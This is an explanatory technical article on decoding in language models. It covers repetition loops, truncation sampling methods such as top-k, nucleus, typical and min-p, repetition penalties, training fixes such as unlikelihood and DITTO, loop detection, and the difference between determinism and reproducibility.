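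Models can still loop when users follow this advice. In *Qwen/Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (and FP8) has landed*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, a user reports that the model repeated endlessly at the recommended settings and every other setting they tried. Sometimes it called the same tool with the same inputs dozens of times. In *Gemini 3 Flash Preview*, a thread on Google's forum, a developer estimates that 3% to 5% of responses to logic and programming tasks ran to the token limit, in one case by checking a formula on one integer after another. These are individual reports, not controlled measurements. On LoopBench, a benchmark designed to cause loops, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro looped on about 5% of tasks with thinking enabled and default settings, almost always in digits.

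More capable models can also repeat actions without repeating text. In *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* (2026), models try to get from one Wikipedia article to another by following links. Gemini 3 looped in 86% of the hard games, and it won only 10% of those but all of the others. The loops may not have caused the losses, since harder games could lead to both. Either way, an operator who checks only for repeated sentences would miss an agent that keeps visiting the same pages but words its reasons differently each time.

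## Sampling that cuts off unlikely tokens

Raising the temperature helps a model leave a loop, but it also makes unlikely tokens more likely. Even at a temperature of 1, plain sampling from GPT-2 drew enough unlikely tokens to produce nonsense. The usual remedy is truncation sampling, which removes the least likely tokens at each step and samples from the rest.

### How rare tokens spoil a long text

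Holtzman and colleagues blame an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens that each have a very low probability but whose combined probability is too high. Suppose 50,000 unsuitable tokens each have a probability of 1 in 5 million. Their combined probability is 1%, so a text of 200 tokens will contain two of them on average. The chance that it contains none is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. Even if their combined probability were only 0.1%, about 18% of such texts would contain at least one.

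Zhang and colleagues trace the problem to the training objective, which penalizes a model much more for missing text that people write than for allowing text that nobody would write. The error on each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, measured in nats. If a model gives 1% of its probability to nonsense and lowers the probability of every good token proportionally, its error rises by only 0.01 nats per token. If it gives a good token a probability of 0.0001 instead of 0.01, its error rises by 4.6 nats each time that token occurs.

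Lowering the temperature also makes unlikely tokens less likely, but in Holtzman's experiment, temperatures below 0.9 sharply increased repetition. Truncation removes the unlikely tokens and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged.

### Top-k, nucleus and typical sampling

Every truncation method selects a set $S$ of allowed tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to one:

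$$P'(x) = \frac{P(x)}{\sum_{y \in S} P(y)} \quad \text{for } x \in S, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

The methods differ only in how they choose $S$. Take a vocabulary of four tokens, A, B, C and D, with probabilities 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1.

Top-k sampling keeps the $k$ most probable tokens. With $k = 2$, it keeps A and B, whose probabilities total 0.8, and rescales those probabilities to 0.75 and 0.25.

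Nucleus sampling, or top-p, keeps the smallest set of top tokens that satisfies

$$\sum_{x \in S} P(x) \geq p$$

With $p = 0.75$, A alone is not enough, so nucleus sampling adds B and stops at a total of 0.8. Top-k chose the same set, but the two methods can differ when the probabilities change. If A had a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, nucleus sampling would keep only A, while top-k would still allow a second token. When the model is naming a character, hundreds of tokens may be suitable, and a small $k$ excludes most of them. Holtzman and colleagues report that the nucleus usually contains between one and a thousand tokens.

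Typical sampling, which Meister and colleagues introduced, ranks tokens by how close their surprise is to the entropy, the average surprise expected at that step:

$$d(x) = \left| -\ln P(x) - H \right|$$

It then adds tokens in that order until their total probability reaches a threshold $\tau$. The entropy of the example is 1.089 nats.

| Token | Probability | Surprise (nats) | Distance from the entropy |
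|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.2 | 1.609 | 0.520 |
| A | 0.6 | 0.511 | 0.578 |
| C | 0.1 | 2.303 | 1.214 |
| D | 0.1 | 2.303 | 1.214 |

With $\tau = 0.75$, typical sampling keeps B and A, the same set as before. With $\tau = 0.2$, B reaches the threshold by itself, so the method always picks B, although A is three times as probable. Typical sampling can therefore remove tokens for being too predictable as well as too surprising, in line with Meister's hypothesis that people avoid both. When the set is narrowed to one token, top-k and nucleus sampling become greedy decoding, whereas typical sampling can keep a token that greedy decoding would never choose.

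Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Truncation Samplers Are Nested*, checked about 2.8 million steps of text on mathematics and science problems and found that typical sampling with $\tau = 0.2$ would have dropped the top token at 8.8% of those steps. The rate ranged from 2.5% to 24.3% depending on the model and task. Raising the threshold to $\tau = 0.95$ almost removes the effect, because the other tokens can reach that threshold without the top token only if the top token's probability is 0.05 or less.

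Truncation is better at preventing loops than at ending them. Plain sampling will eventually leave a loop whose tokens each have a probability of 0.99, but nucleus sampling with $p = 0.95$ keeps only the loop token at each step, so it cannot leave. Holtzman and colleagues found that every sampling method became repetitive when its setting was too narrow.

### What human readers preferred

Holtzman and colleagues wanted a score that falls when text is poor or lacks variety. For each method, they had 20 people rate each of 200 passages for how typical it seemed. A classifier then tried to separate human passages from machine ones, using only these ratings and the model's probability for each passage. The score, HUSE, is close to 1 when the classifier cannot tell the two kinds of passage apart.

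| Method | HUSE |
|---|---|
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Top-k sampling, k = 640 | 0.94 |
| Temperature 0.9, no truncation | 0.79 |
| Plain sampling | 0.67 |
| Top-k sampling, k = 40 | 0.19 |
| Top-k sampling, k = 40, temperature 0.7 | 0.08 |

Nucleus sampling scored highest, but raising $k$ from 40 to 640 made far more difference than switching from top-k to nucleus sampling. The classifier could also recognise the text by its unusually high probability, so the score of 0.19 does not show that people disliked it.

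The scores for top-k and nucleus sampling also come from modified versions of the methods people use. Both methods give zero probability to any passage that contains an excluded token, as nearly all long human passages do. The classifier could therefore identify human text easily, and both methods initially scored close to 0. Holtzman and colleagues got usable scores by mixing the full distribution back in with a weight of 0.1.

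Zhang and colleagues compared methods more fairly by matching them for diversity, since any method can improve its average quality by favoring likely tokens more strongly. They tested 20 combinations of method and setting on GPT-2 Large, generated nearly 10,000 continuations of 30 tokens each, and collected more than 38,000 paired ratings. Plain sampling produced the most diverse text and the worst. The usual methods were about equally good when diversity was high, but when it was low, nucleus sampling beat top-k, and top-k beat temperature alone. The raters often disagreed, with an agreement score of 0.20 out of a possible 1. The ranking at low diversity also may not hold for longer text, because 30 tokens leave little room for loops.

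Two other results suggest that a text's quality depends on more than its total probability. Raters preferred samples drawn at a temperature of 0.7 to plain samples with the same total probability, possibly because a plain sample can reach that total by combining many predictable tokens with one very bad one. Zhang and colleagues also built a method that favoured texts with a high total probability but rejected those in the likelihood trap. It consistently did worse than the methods that work token by token.

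For each method, Meister and colleagues had five people rate each of 200 stories and 200 news summaries from 1 to 5. The stories came from a version of GPT-2 Large trained further on stories. The standard errors were about 0.02 for stories and 0.03 for summaries.

| Source of the text | Stories | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 4.12 | 4.31 |
| Plain sampling | 4.13 | 4.29 |
| Top-k sampling, k = 30 | 4.13 | 4.31 |
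| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.95 | 4.13 | 4.26 |
| Typical sampling, τ = 0.2 | 4.15 | 4.27 |
| Typical sampling, τ = 0.95 | 4.13 | 4.32 |
| Beam search, width 5 | – | 4.35 |

The story ratings show no clear difference between the methods. Even plain sampling, which did badly in the other two studies, scored as well as human writers. Further training on stories may have reduced the unreliable tail, or the raters may have been unable to detect the differences. For summaries, where the article largely determines the content, beam search scored slightly higher than the other methods.

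Rating stories one at a time also does not reveal faults that appear only across a collection. Typical sampling with $\tau = 0.2$ had the highest story rating, but its MAUVE score was only 0.78, compared with 0.96 at $\tau = 0.95$. Typical sampling had a clearer advantage in repetition, which stayed near the human level for most values of $\tau$, whereas many values of $k$ and $p$ produced too much.

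### Why cutting off the tail works

*Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) traces part of the tail to the model's last layer, which computes each logit from a context vector and a token vector. In GPT-2, these vectors have around a thousand entries, but the vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so the model cannot set every logit independently. A context vector that raises one token's logit also raises the logits of tokens with similar vectors. This limit, called the softmax bottleneck, causes some errors no matter how long the model is trained.

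Their argument for truncation starts from an assumption about how large these errors are. Let $p_i$ be the true probability of token $i$ and $q_i$ the model's estimate, and suppose the model never underestimates a token by more than a fixed factor:

$$q_i \geq e^{-\delta} p_i \quad \text{for every token } i$$

All tokens other than $i$ then have a combined estimate of at least $e^{-\delta}(1 - p_i)$. Since the estimates add up to one,

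$$q_i \leq 1 - e^{-\delta}(1 - p_i)$$

A token that could never come next has $p_i = 0$, so the model's estimate of its probability is at most $1 - e^{-\delta}$. A cutoff above that value removes every impossible token. For example, if the model always assigns each token at least 95% of its true probability, no impossible token can get more than 5%.

A 5% cutoff would also remove many good tokens. If a hundred names suit a character equally well, each has a probability of 1% and the cutoff removes them all. Operators usually set much lower cutoffs, but the guarantee then requires an almost perfect model. With a cutoff of 0.0003, the lowest that Khanbayov and Kurban tested, the guarantee holds only if the model assigns every token at least 99.97% of its true probability.

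The guarantee covers the worst case, in which all the misplaced probability goes to a single impossible token. Real models probably spread it over thousands of such tokens, so each gets little and a low cutoff still removes most of them. The theorem therefore explains why a cutoff can work, but it doesn't determine which value operators should choose.

Finlayson and colleagues also used the bottleneck to design a method that can reject a token and keep a less probable one. In their toy example, the model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.33, 0.50 and 0.17. Because of the limits of its last layer, the model would produce these same numbers if the true probabilities were 0, 0.70 and 0.30, so the first token might be impossible. Under the paper's assumptions, the third token's true probability can't be zero, so the method keeps the third token and rejects the first.

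On GPT-2, this method improved MAUVE scores at narrow settings for all four model sizes, which suggests that the bottleneck causes some of the errors. Human raters preferred it only slightly to an ordinary cutoff, by 43% to 38% in one comparison and 48% to 47% in another. It also added about a tenth of a second per token, which is too slow for most uses.

### Min-p and the dispute over its evidence

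Nucleus sampling works less well at high temperatures, because flatter probabilities mean that many more tokens are needed to reach the same total. Min-p sampling, which Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Turning Up the Heat*, propose as a remedy, compares each token with the most probable one:

$$S = \{x : P(x) \geq p_{\text{base}} \times p_{\text{max}}\}$$

With $p_{\text{base}} = 0.2$, the cutoff in the four-token example is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, so the method keeps A and B.

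Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a sentence about a rainbow that ends "dispersion of". At a temperature of 1, the model gives "light" a probability of 98.3%. At a temperature of 3, this falls to 34.4%, and nucleus sampling with $p = 0.9$ keeps "water", "moisture" and many other tokens. Min-p with a base of 0.1 sets the cutoff at 3.44% and keeps only "light" and "sunlight".

The paper tests both methods on Mistral 7B. GPQA has hard science questions with four options each, so guessing would score 25%. GSM8K has school mathematics problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

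| Temperature | GPQA, nucleus | GPQA, min-p | GSM8K, nucleus | GSM8K, min-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 29.0 | 29.2 | 36.1 | 35.2 |
| 1.0 | 25.0 | 25.9 | 27.7 | 30.9 |
| 1.5 | 24.8 | 28.1 | 0.7 | 18.4 |
| 2.0 | 6.5 | 26.3 | 0.0 | 6.2 |

Min-p did much better at high temperatures, but the GPQA scores there were hardly above chance. They show that the model could still give usable answers, but not that it reasoned well. On GSM8K, both methods did best at a temperature of 0.7, where their scores were about equal, so an operator who wants correct answers would gain little from min-p in this test.

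Nguyen and colleagues also reported that human readers preferred min-p for creative writing. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, re-examined the data and found that the original paper had left out the scores for sampling without truncation, a third of the total. It had also pooled all settings, including one ($p = 0.1$) that put nucleus sampling at a disadvantage, into a single test. Schaeffer and colleagues tested 12 comparisons separately at the wider settings. Min-p was significantly better in five, but in only one after they corrected for the number of tests.

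Nguyen's team added the missing scores and ran a second study with longer stories and different settings. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, min-p again outscored the other methods only under conditions where its own scores were lower than elsewhere. Nguyen's team still concludes in the revised paper that min-p is better in both quality and diversity, and Schaeffer (2026) has since repeated the objections.

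Part of the dispute is over how much each method was tuned. The best of twenty settings will usually beat the best of two, even if the methods are equally good. In the tests where another language model judged the writing, min-p was tried with about twice as many settings as nucleus sampling and ten times as many as sampling without truncation. Schaeffer and colleagues ran GSM8K on nine models at 31 temperatures, using about 6,000 hours of GPU time. With equal numbers of settings, the methods performed about equally well. A second run with different prompts gave min-p higher scores on 2 of 12 models.

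The two papers address partly different questions. Nguyen and colleagues mostly compare methods at the same temperature, and min-p clearly performs better at high temperatures on these benchmarks. When Schaeffer and colleagues compare each method at its best temperature, the advantage mostly disappears. However, their sweep covers only one benchmark, so it provides little evidence about creative writing, which is what min-p's supporters mainly recommend it for.

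### Does the choice of rule still matter?

About a dozen truncation rules are now in use. Khanbayov and Kurban point out that nearly all of them, though not typical sampling, keep an unbroken run of tokens from the top of the ranking. At any step, one rule's set must therefore contain the other's. If the smaller set has total probability $Z_A$ and the larger $Z_B$, the two rules can share random draws so that they pick different tokens with a probability of only

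$$1 - \frac{Z_A}{Z_B}$$

In the four-token example, suppose one rule keeps A and B, which have a total probability of 0.8, and another keeps A, B and C, which have a total of 0.9. After the kept probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1, the second rule picks C, which the first excludes, with a probability of 1 − 0.8/0.9, or about 11%.

Small differences between sampling rules add up over a long text. If two rules disagree at 1% of steps, about 92% of their paired texts will have diverged after 256 tokens. Khanbayov and Kurban compared min-p (base 0.05) with nucleus sampling ($p = 0.95$) on Qwen3-1.7B, a small recent model. On GSM8K problems, 73% of the paired texts had diverged after 256 tokens and 93.5% after 1,024.

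Different wording rarely changed the result. In one pair, the texts diverged at the ninth token, but both reached the correct answer. Across eight pairs of rules or settings, accuracy never differed by more than about 2.4 percentage points. This fits Zenn and Geiping's finding that no decoding method reliably beat ordinary low-temperature sampling.

Many published comparisons are too small to detect such differences. Khanbayov and Kurban estimate that detecting a one-point gap with one answer per problem takes roughly 15,000 to 24,000 problems, or between 800 and 16,000 if the two sampling rules share random draws. The 2025 AIME has only 30 problems, so each would need about 210 answers even with shared draws. Under a less favourable estimate of the variation between problems, no number of answers would be enough.

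Researchers continue to propose new rules, often for use at extreme temperatures. *Min-k Sampling* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) looks for a sharp drop in the ranked logits and discards the tokens below it. Temperature divides every logit by the same number, so a rule that uses relative drops keeps the same tokens at any temperature. The paper reports that this method produces better text than others at settings where rules based on probabilities fail.

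For current models at ordinary temperatures, choosing a sensible setting probably matters more than choosing between top-k, nucleus and min-p sampling. The evidence comes mainly from short-answer mathematics and science questions. Khanbayov and Kurban caution that developers designed these rules for open-ended writing, where many continuations are acceptable and the number of tokens allowed may matter more.

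## Avoiding repetition without randomness

Sampling avoids loops by sometimes choosing a token other than the most probable one. A deterministic rule can do this too, for example by lowering the scores of tokens the model has already used. Some tasks need neither, because greedy decoding rarely loops when the output is short or the input largely determines it.

### Where greedy decoding works

*On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (Wiher, Meister and Cotterell, 2022) compares decoding methods across several tasks. More probable text was generally better in translation and summarisation but generally worse in story writing. The table gives average human ratings on an eight-point scale for dialogue and summaries, BLEU for German-to-English translation, and the share of stories that failed Holtzman's test for a loop.

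| Method | Dialogue | Summaries | Translation | Stories ending in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 4.66 | 3.67 | 40.1 | 98.5% |
| Beam search, width 5 | 4.50 | 5.24 | 41.0 | 90.7% |
| Top-k sampling, k = 30 | 4.23 | 4.28 | 27.6 | 0.5% |
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.85 | 3.91 | 3.98 | 29.4 | 5.7% |
| Plain sampling | 3.33 | 1.83 | 17.4 | 0.1% |

Greedy decoding did well in dialogue and translation, but almost all of its stories looped. In every other task, fewer than 1% of outputs looped. Raters still put greedy summaries below those from top-k and nucleus sampling, so avoiding loops was not enough to make a good summary. Each task used a different model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the task.

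In most results from instruction-tuned models, greedy decoding does as well as sampling or better. *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared greedy decoding with plain sampling at a temperature of 1 on seven benchmarks. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 58.5% with greedy decoding and 31.8% with sampling. GPT-4-Turbo's scores were closer, at 89.6% and 84.1%. Sampling did slightly better for most models on AlpacaEval, which consists of relatively simple open-ended requests. But plain sampling at a temperature of 1 is a weak baseline, since it sometimes draws very unlikely tokens and one wrong token can break a program.

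The advantage mostly disappears against milder sampling. Renze and Guven (2024), in *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, gave nine models multiple-choice questions and found no significant change in accuracy between temperatures of 0 and 1. They recommend 0 because it makes results easier to reproduce without reducing accuracy. But eight of the nine models answered only 100 questions, and the statistical test did not account for the same questions being used at every temperature, so the experiment could easily have missed small differences.

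Tests of code generation give similar results. In *EVALOOOP* (2025), 13 models lasted an average of 6.38 rounds of a repeated programming task with greedy decoding and 6.37 with sampling. *3DCodeBench* (2026) tested Gemini 3 models on writing code for 3D objects. For Flash and Pro, quality was indistinguishable at temperatures of 0, 0.7 and 1. The smaller Flash Lite did best at 0.7. At zero, its reasoning rose sharply to about 63,000 tokens per object, which an operator who checks only the finished object would miss.

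*Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) compared greedy decoding with a temperature of 0.7 on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. The measured benefit of step-by-step reasoning changed by only −0.2 points against one baseline and −0.7 against another, both within the margin of error. Accuracy itself could still have changed if it shifted by similar amounts with and without reasoning.

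Some of the evidence favours sampling. *Balancing Diversity and Risk in LLM Sampling* (2024) reports that, with better-chosen settings, every sampling method it tested beat greedy decoding on HumanEval. But greedy decoding solved only about 2.4% of the problems, so the comparison is weak evidence about models that can program well. The evidence for sampling is clearer in long mathematical working. In *Beyond Sharpening*, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B answered 12.7% of problems correctly with greedy decoding and 31.5% at a temperature of 0.6.

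### Penalties on tokens already used

In its usual form, a repetition penalty replaces the logit $z_i$ of a token that has already appeared with

$$z_i' = \begin{cases} z_i/\theta & \text{if } z_i > 0 \\ \theta z_i & \text{if } z_i \leq 0 \end{cases}$$

where $\theta$ is greater than 1. The two cases are necessary because dividing a negative logit by $\theta$ would raise it. A presence penalty instead subtracts a fixed amount:

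$$z_i' = z_i - \beta$$

Greedy decoding then takes the token with the highest adjusted score, so the whole procedure remains deterministic.

A presence penalty works better before a loop is established. If the loop token has probability 0.99 and an unused token has the remaining 0.01, their logits differ by ln 99, or about 4.6. A presence penalty of 1.5 is too small to change the choice, and it doesn't grow as the token repeats. A frequency penalty does grow, because it subtracts a fixed amount for each earlier use. At 0.5 per use, it would overcome this gap after ten uses, if self-reinforcement did not widen the gap in the meantime.

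Zhu and colleagues tested a repetition penalty on GPT-2 XL. Used alone, it tended to end texts early, because the end-of-text token had not yet appeared and so kept its full score. Their method, penalty decoding, also discourages early endings and applies the repetition penalty only to recent tokens, such as the last 100. The table compares MAUVE scores and the share of steps at which each method chose the model's top token.

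| Method | Random draws | MAUVE | Top token taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | No | 0.270 | 100% |
| Greedy decoding with repetition penalty | No | 0.813 | 55% |
| Penalty decoding | No | 0.954 | 56% |
| Contrastive search | No | 0.925 | 77% |
| Nucleus sampling | Yes | 0.945 | 54% |

Human judges preferred penalty decoding, a deterministic rule, to nucleus sampling in 76% of comparisons, although the study used only 50 samples. A language model acting as judge preferred it in 55%. By these measures, a deterministic rule can match nucleus sampling even in open-ended writing.

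Zhu and colleagues argue that random sampling makes models state more falsehoods, which would favour a deterministic penalty, but they did not test factual accuracy systematically. Their own figures give some reason to doubt this argument, because penalty decoding departed from the model's top choice almost as often as nucleus sampling did. Removing the randomness therefore did not keep the text much closer to what the model rated most probable.

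### When the text needs to repeat itself

A repetition penalty applies to necessary repeats as well as loops. Suppose a model is summarising the record of a patient who takes hydralazine, a blood pressure drug. Assume for simplicity that each drug name is one token, and that the model gives "hydralazine" a logit of 10 and "hydroxyzine", an antihistamine, a logit of 8.5. Greedy decoding would select the correct name. But if "hydralazine" has already appeared and "hydroxyzine" has not, a repetition penalty of 1.2 lowers the logit for "hydralazine" to 8.33, and greedy decoding selects the wrong drug. It would repeat this mistake whenever the scores were the same.

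In the version Song and colleagues describe, the repetition penalty also covers tokens in the prompt, so it discourages the model from copying a name out of the record it is summarising, even if the name has not yet appeared in the output. In their tests of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, mathematics scores were highest at a penalty of 0.9, which slightly encourages repetition, and fell as the penalty rose. They attribute this to the need to reuse numbers and conditions from the question. But on AlpacaEval, a penalty of 1.2 helped slightly.

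N-gram blocking is stricter. It forbids any token that would complete a run of $n$ tokens that has already appeared. This makes exact loops of $n$ or more tokens impossible, but it also blocks necessary repeats. With $n = 3$ and words as tokens, a model that has written "5 mg twice daily" for one drug in a medication list cannot write it for the next. After "5 mg", the software forbids "twice", and the model might write "once" instead. Blocking therefore suits short news summaries better than prescriptions, contracts or code.

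Contrastive search, which Su and colleagues proposed in 2022, penalises similarity in meaning and context instead of exact reuse. At each step, it considers the $k$ most probable tokens and chooses the one with the highest value of

$$(1-\alpha)\,P(v) - \alpha \max_j \text{sim}(h_v, h_j)$$

Here $h_v$ is the model's internal vector for candidate $v$, $h_j$ is the vector for an earlier token, and sim measures how closely the two vectors' directions match. With $\alpha = 0.6$, a candidate with probability 0.6 and a similarity of 0.95 scores −0.33. A candidate with probability 0.3 and a similarity of 0.4 scores −0.12, so the decoder selects it.

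The model has to process every candidate to obtain its vector, which adds computation to each step. Zhu and colleagues also say the method requires retraining the model, but they got the high score in the table using the publicly available GPT-2 XL, so retraining doesn't seem to be essential.

### Training the model to repeat less

With unlikelihood training, operators can keep ordinary greedy decoding or beam search. At each step, Welleck and colleagues add a penalty to the usual training loss:

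$$-\log P(x_t) - \alpha \sum_{c \in C} \log\bigl(1 - P(c)\bigr)$$

Minimizing the first term raises the probability of the correct next token $x_t$. The set $C$ contains all earlier tokens in the passage except the correct one. With $\alpha = 1$, an unwanted repeat with probability 0.9 adds 2.3 to the loss, and one with probability 0.1 adds 0.1. The penalty does not apply to necessary repeats during training because the correct token is never in $C$.

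This version trains only on human text, which contains few loops, so in a second stage the model writes its own greedy continuations and the loss penalises tokens in repeated phrases. Together, the two stages reduced the share of four-word runs that were duplicates in greedy text from 44.2% to 5.8%. With beam search, it fell from 52.3% to 1.3%, close to the human rate of 0.6%.

Human judges compared beam search from the retrained model with nucleus sampling from the original. Crowdworkers preferred the retrained model in 59% of comparisons, which was not statistically significant. Outside language researchers, who did not know which model was which, preferred it in 83%, which was significant. Against beam search with four-word blocking, crowdworkers preferred the retrained model in 60% of comparisons and the researchers preferred it in 74%.

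DITTO, the method Xu and colleagues use to make each copy of a sentence less probable than the last, targets self-reinforcement directly. They repeat a sentence from the training data until it fills the context, then train on these artificial loops and normal text in equal parts. If a token has probability $p_{n-1}$ in one copy and $p_n$ in the next, its loss is

$$-\log\bigl(1 - |p_n - \lambda p_{n-1}|\bigr)$$

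DITTO's loss is lowest when $p_n = \lambda p_{n-1}$, where $p_n$ is a token's probability in the $n$th copy of a repeated sentence. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a token at 0.8 should fall to 0.4 in the next copy and 0.2 in the one after, so greedy decoding soon picks a different token. With $\lambda = 1$, the loss would only stop the probability from rising. Because the artificial loops used in training repeat whole sentences, DITTO discourages repeated names and set phrases less than a rule against every repeat would.

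In Xu's tests, the probability of a repeated sentence fell rapidly with each copy after DITTO training, but still rose after unlikelihood training. DITTO lowered the rate of duplicate sentences in greedy text from 14.5% to 2.85% and slightly improved the model's predictions of human text. Judges preferred its greedy output to the original model's in 84% of comparisons, and to the two-stage unlikelihood model's in 65%.

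Greedy decoding with DITTO was still worse than sampling. DITTO raised the MAUVE score of greedy text from 0.34 to 0.77, but nucleus sampling from the original model scored 0.94. In DITTO's greedy text, 22% of four-word sequences were still duplicates.

Training for correct answers can also reduce repetition. *Beyond Sharpening* reports that 25 steps of reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's greedy accuracy on MATH-500 from 9.4% to 63.4%. A variant that adjusted only about 40 tokens per step reached 63.6%. Of the answers it corrected, 38% changed within the first tenth of the response, mostly because the model no longer began by repeating the problem.

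### Repetition in a banking system

*Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (Wang, Zou and Min, 2025) describes a system that explains the code behind bank transactions. For each piece of code, a model lists the business rules, identifies the functions the code calls and writes a flowchart in PlantUML, a text language for diagrams. Under greedy decoding, 11 of 14 runs looped, increasing processing time from about 28 minutes to between 40 and 160. The model cycled through similar rules about frozen accounts, listed one function dozens of times, or kept writing "endif", the statement that closes a branch of a flowchart.

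The methods tested were beam search, a presence penalty and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of good and bad outputs. The bad outputs were texts with 2, 4, 8 or 16 repeats.

| Fix | Where they tried it | Loop rate before | Loop rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search, width 5, early stopping | Whole runs | 77.3% | 0% |
| Beam search, width 5, no early stopping | Whole runs | 77.3% | 60% |
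| Presence penalty of 1.2 | Business rules | 30% | 0% |
| DPO | Business rules | 13–30% | 0% |
| DPO | Function lists | 60% | 2% |
| DPO | Flowcharts | 45% | 0% |

Beam search avoided repetition because of early stopping, which ends the search as soon as it has five complete texts. A text stuck in a loop never completes. The result is compatible with the severe repetition that Welleck and colleagues found in beam search, because they made every text run to 100 tokens. Keeping five candidates took about five times as much cache memory. The paper gives the average processing time as 27.8 minutes in one place and 33.2 in another, but both are far below the 91.9 minutes for greedy decoding.

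The presence penalty fixed repetition only in the business rules. Wang and colleagues do not explain why it failed elsewhere, but flowcharts need "endif" many times, and a fixed penalty is the same for the second use as for the fiftieth. Even on business rules, a penalty of 2.0 lowered the quality score by 5%. DPO worked on all three kinds of output, but took 15 to 18 GPU-hours for each.

These results show that a deterministic system can stop looping, but they are weaker evidence that its output was correct. For beam search, the reported success rate is the share of runs without repetition. Some figures are also hard to interpret. For example, a single pass over the 25 function-list test cases could not produce a loop rate of 2%, because each case counts for 4%.

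### Detecting loops while the model writes

An operator can also leave decoding unchanged until a loop appears. LoopGuard, the software that ends loops by deleting repeated text from the model's cache, works this way. Xu, Wu and colleagues designed it to monitor the last 256 tokens for three warning signs:

- Fewer than 20% of the tokens are distinct.
- The text compresses to less than 12% of its original size.
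- The model has given its top token a probability above 0.9 for more than six steps in a row.

LoopGuard intervenes only if at least two signs of repetition are present and further checks show that the repetition is persisting. It then keeps the opening instructions and selected parts of the other context.

With LoopGuard, two small models looped in 1.3% to 2.7% of runs on the loop-inducing prompts described earlier. Timing mattered a great deal, as pruning the cache constantly left a loop rate of 79.8%, and relying on the model's confidence alone left 35.4%. The full method intervened about five times per text. It did not hurt performance on a separate test of questions about long documents, where the model scored 53.6 with LoopGuard and 50.5 with its full cache.

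The loop rate counts only outputs that used at least 2,480 of the 2,500 allowed tokens, so a text that looped, recovered and ended earlier would count as a success even if it still contained the repeated passage. The main test also did not check whether the recovered answers were correct. Xu, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that LoopGuard may miss text that repeats the same idea in different words, as many loops in reasoning models do at first.

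## Deterministic, reproducible and greedy are different properties

Beam search, contrastive search and greedy decoding with a repetition penalty all choose tokens without random numbers, so an operator can avoid loops and keep a deterministic rule. Such a rule does not guarantee the same text on every run, though, and a system can produce the same text every time even if it samples.

### From a deterministic rule to a correct answer

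A decoding rule is deterministic if it always selects the same token from the same logits. This definition covers only the last step of the computation, so the logits themselves may still vary.

Run-to-run determinism means that the whole program gives bit-identical results whenever it receives exactly the same inputs. Greedy decoding doesn't guarantee this. Suppose a kernel, a small program that carries out one operation on a GPU, adds up partial sums in whatever order its parallel parts finish. Rounding makes the total depend slightly on that order, so the logits can differ between runs and greedy decoding may pick a different token. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, point out that the kernels language models use to compute logits don't add numbers this way. Run-to-run determinism therefore usually holds on a fixed set-up.

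For a user, reproducibility means that sending the same request twice gives the same output. Run-to-run determinism doesn't ensure this, because the user's request is only part of the program's input. Servers process requests from many users together in batches, and the size of the batch can change the rounding. The program would give identical results for the same batch, but the user can't control who else is using the server.

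LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reports that the output of SGLang, an open-source program for running language models on servers, can vary even at temperature zero. In 50 trials with the model Qwen3-8B, a single prompt processed in batches of different sizes produced three or four different outputs, depending on the attention software. One longer prompt produced as many as 18. LMSYS does not give the temperature for these trials, but unseeded sampling would probably have produced many more different outputs.

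Users may not need every character to match. Hydari and Iqbal distinguish differences in wording from differences in action. Two replies to a customer can phrase an apology differently and have the same effect. But if an agent writes a database query for "active" accounts on one run and for "active" or "pending" accounts on the next, the two queries retrieve different records even though they differ by only a few tokens.

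Stability under rewording means that different phrasings of the same request get substantively the same answer. A perfectly reproducible system can lack this too, because each phrasing is a different context with its own logits. In Hydari and Iqbal's example, when the request is "refund order please", the logit for looking up the order is 1.15 higher than the logit for escalating the case. If "please refund my order" shifted that difference by 1.2 in favour of escalation, greedy decoding would look up the order for every customer who used the first phrasing and escalate for everyone who used the second.

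Correctness is also a separate property. An agent that refuses every refund, however the customer asks, is stable, but it is wrong whenever the customer is entitled to one. An agent that samples may word its reply differently each time and still make the right decision.

### How seeded sampling repeats itself

Hydari and Iqbal demonstrate reproducible sampling with a script that loads two separate copies of GPT-2 on an ordinary processor and gives each its own random number generator with the same seed. Both copies then sample 40 tokens, each from the top 50 candidates, at a temperature of 0.8. With matching software versions, they should produce identical text.

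This works because the generator is pseudo-random. It keeps an internal number, called its state, and applies a fixed formula to get the next one. A toy generator could use

$$s_{n+1} = (21 s_n + 7) \bmod 100$$

and divide each state by 100 to get a number between 0 and 1. Starting from the seed 42, 21 × 42 + 7 is 889, and the remainder after dividing by 100 is 89, so the first draw is 0.89. The next three are 0.76, 0.03 and 0.70. They look haphazard, but anyone who starts from 42 gets the same four. Real generators use much longer numbers and better formulas.

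The sampler draws a number between 0 and 1 and selects the token whose stretch of that range contains it. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their stretches end at 0.5, 0.8 and 1. A draw of 0.89 selects the third token, 0.76 the second, 0.03 the first and 0.70 the second. In real text generation, the probabilities would change at each step.

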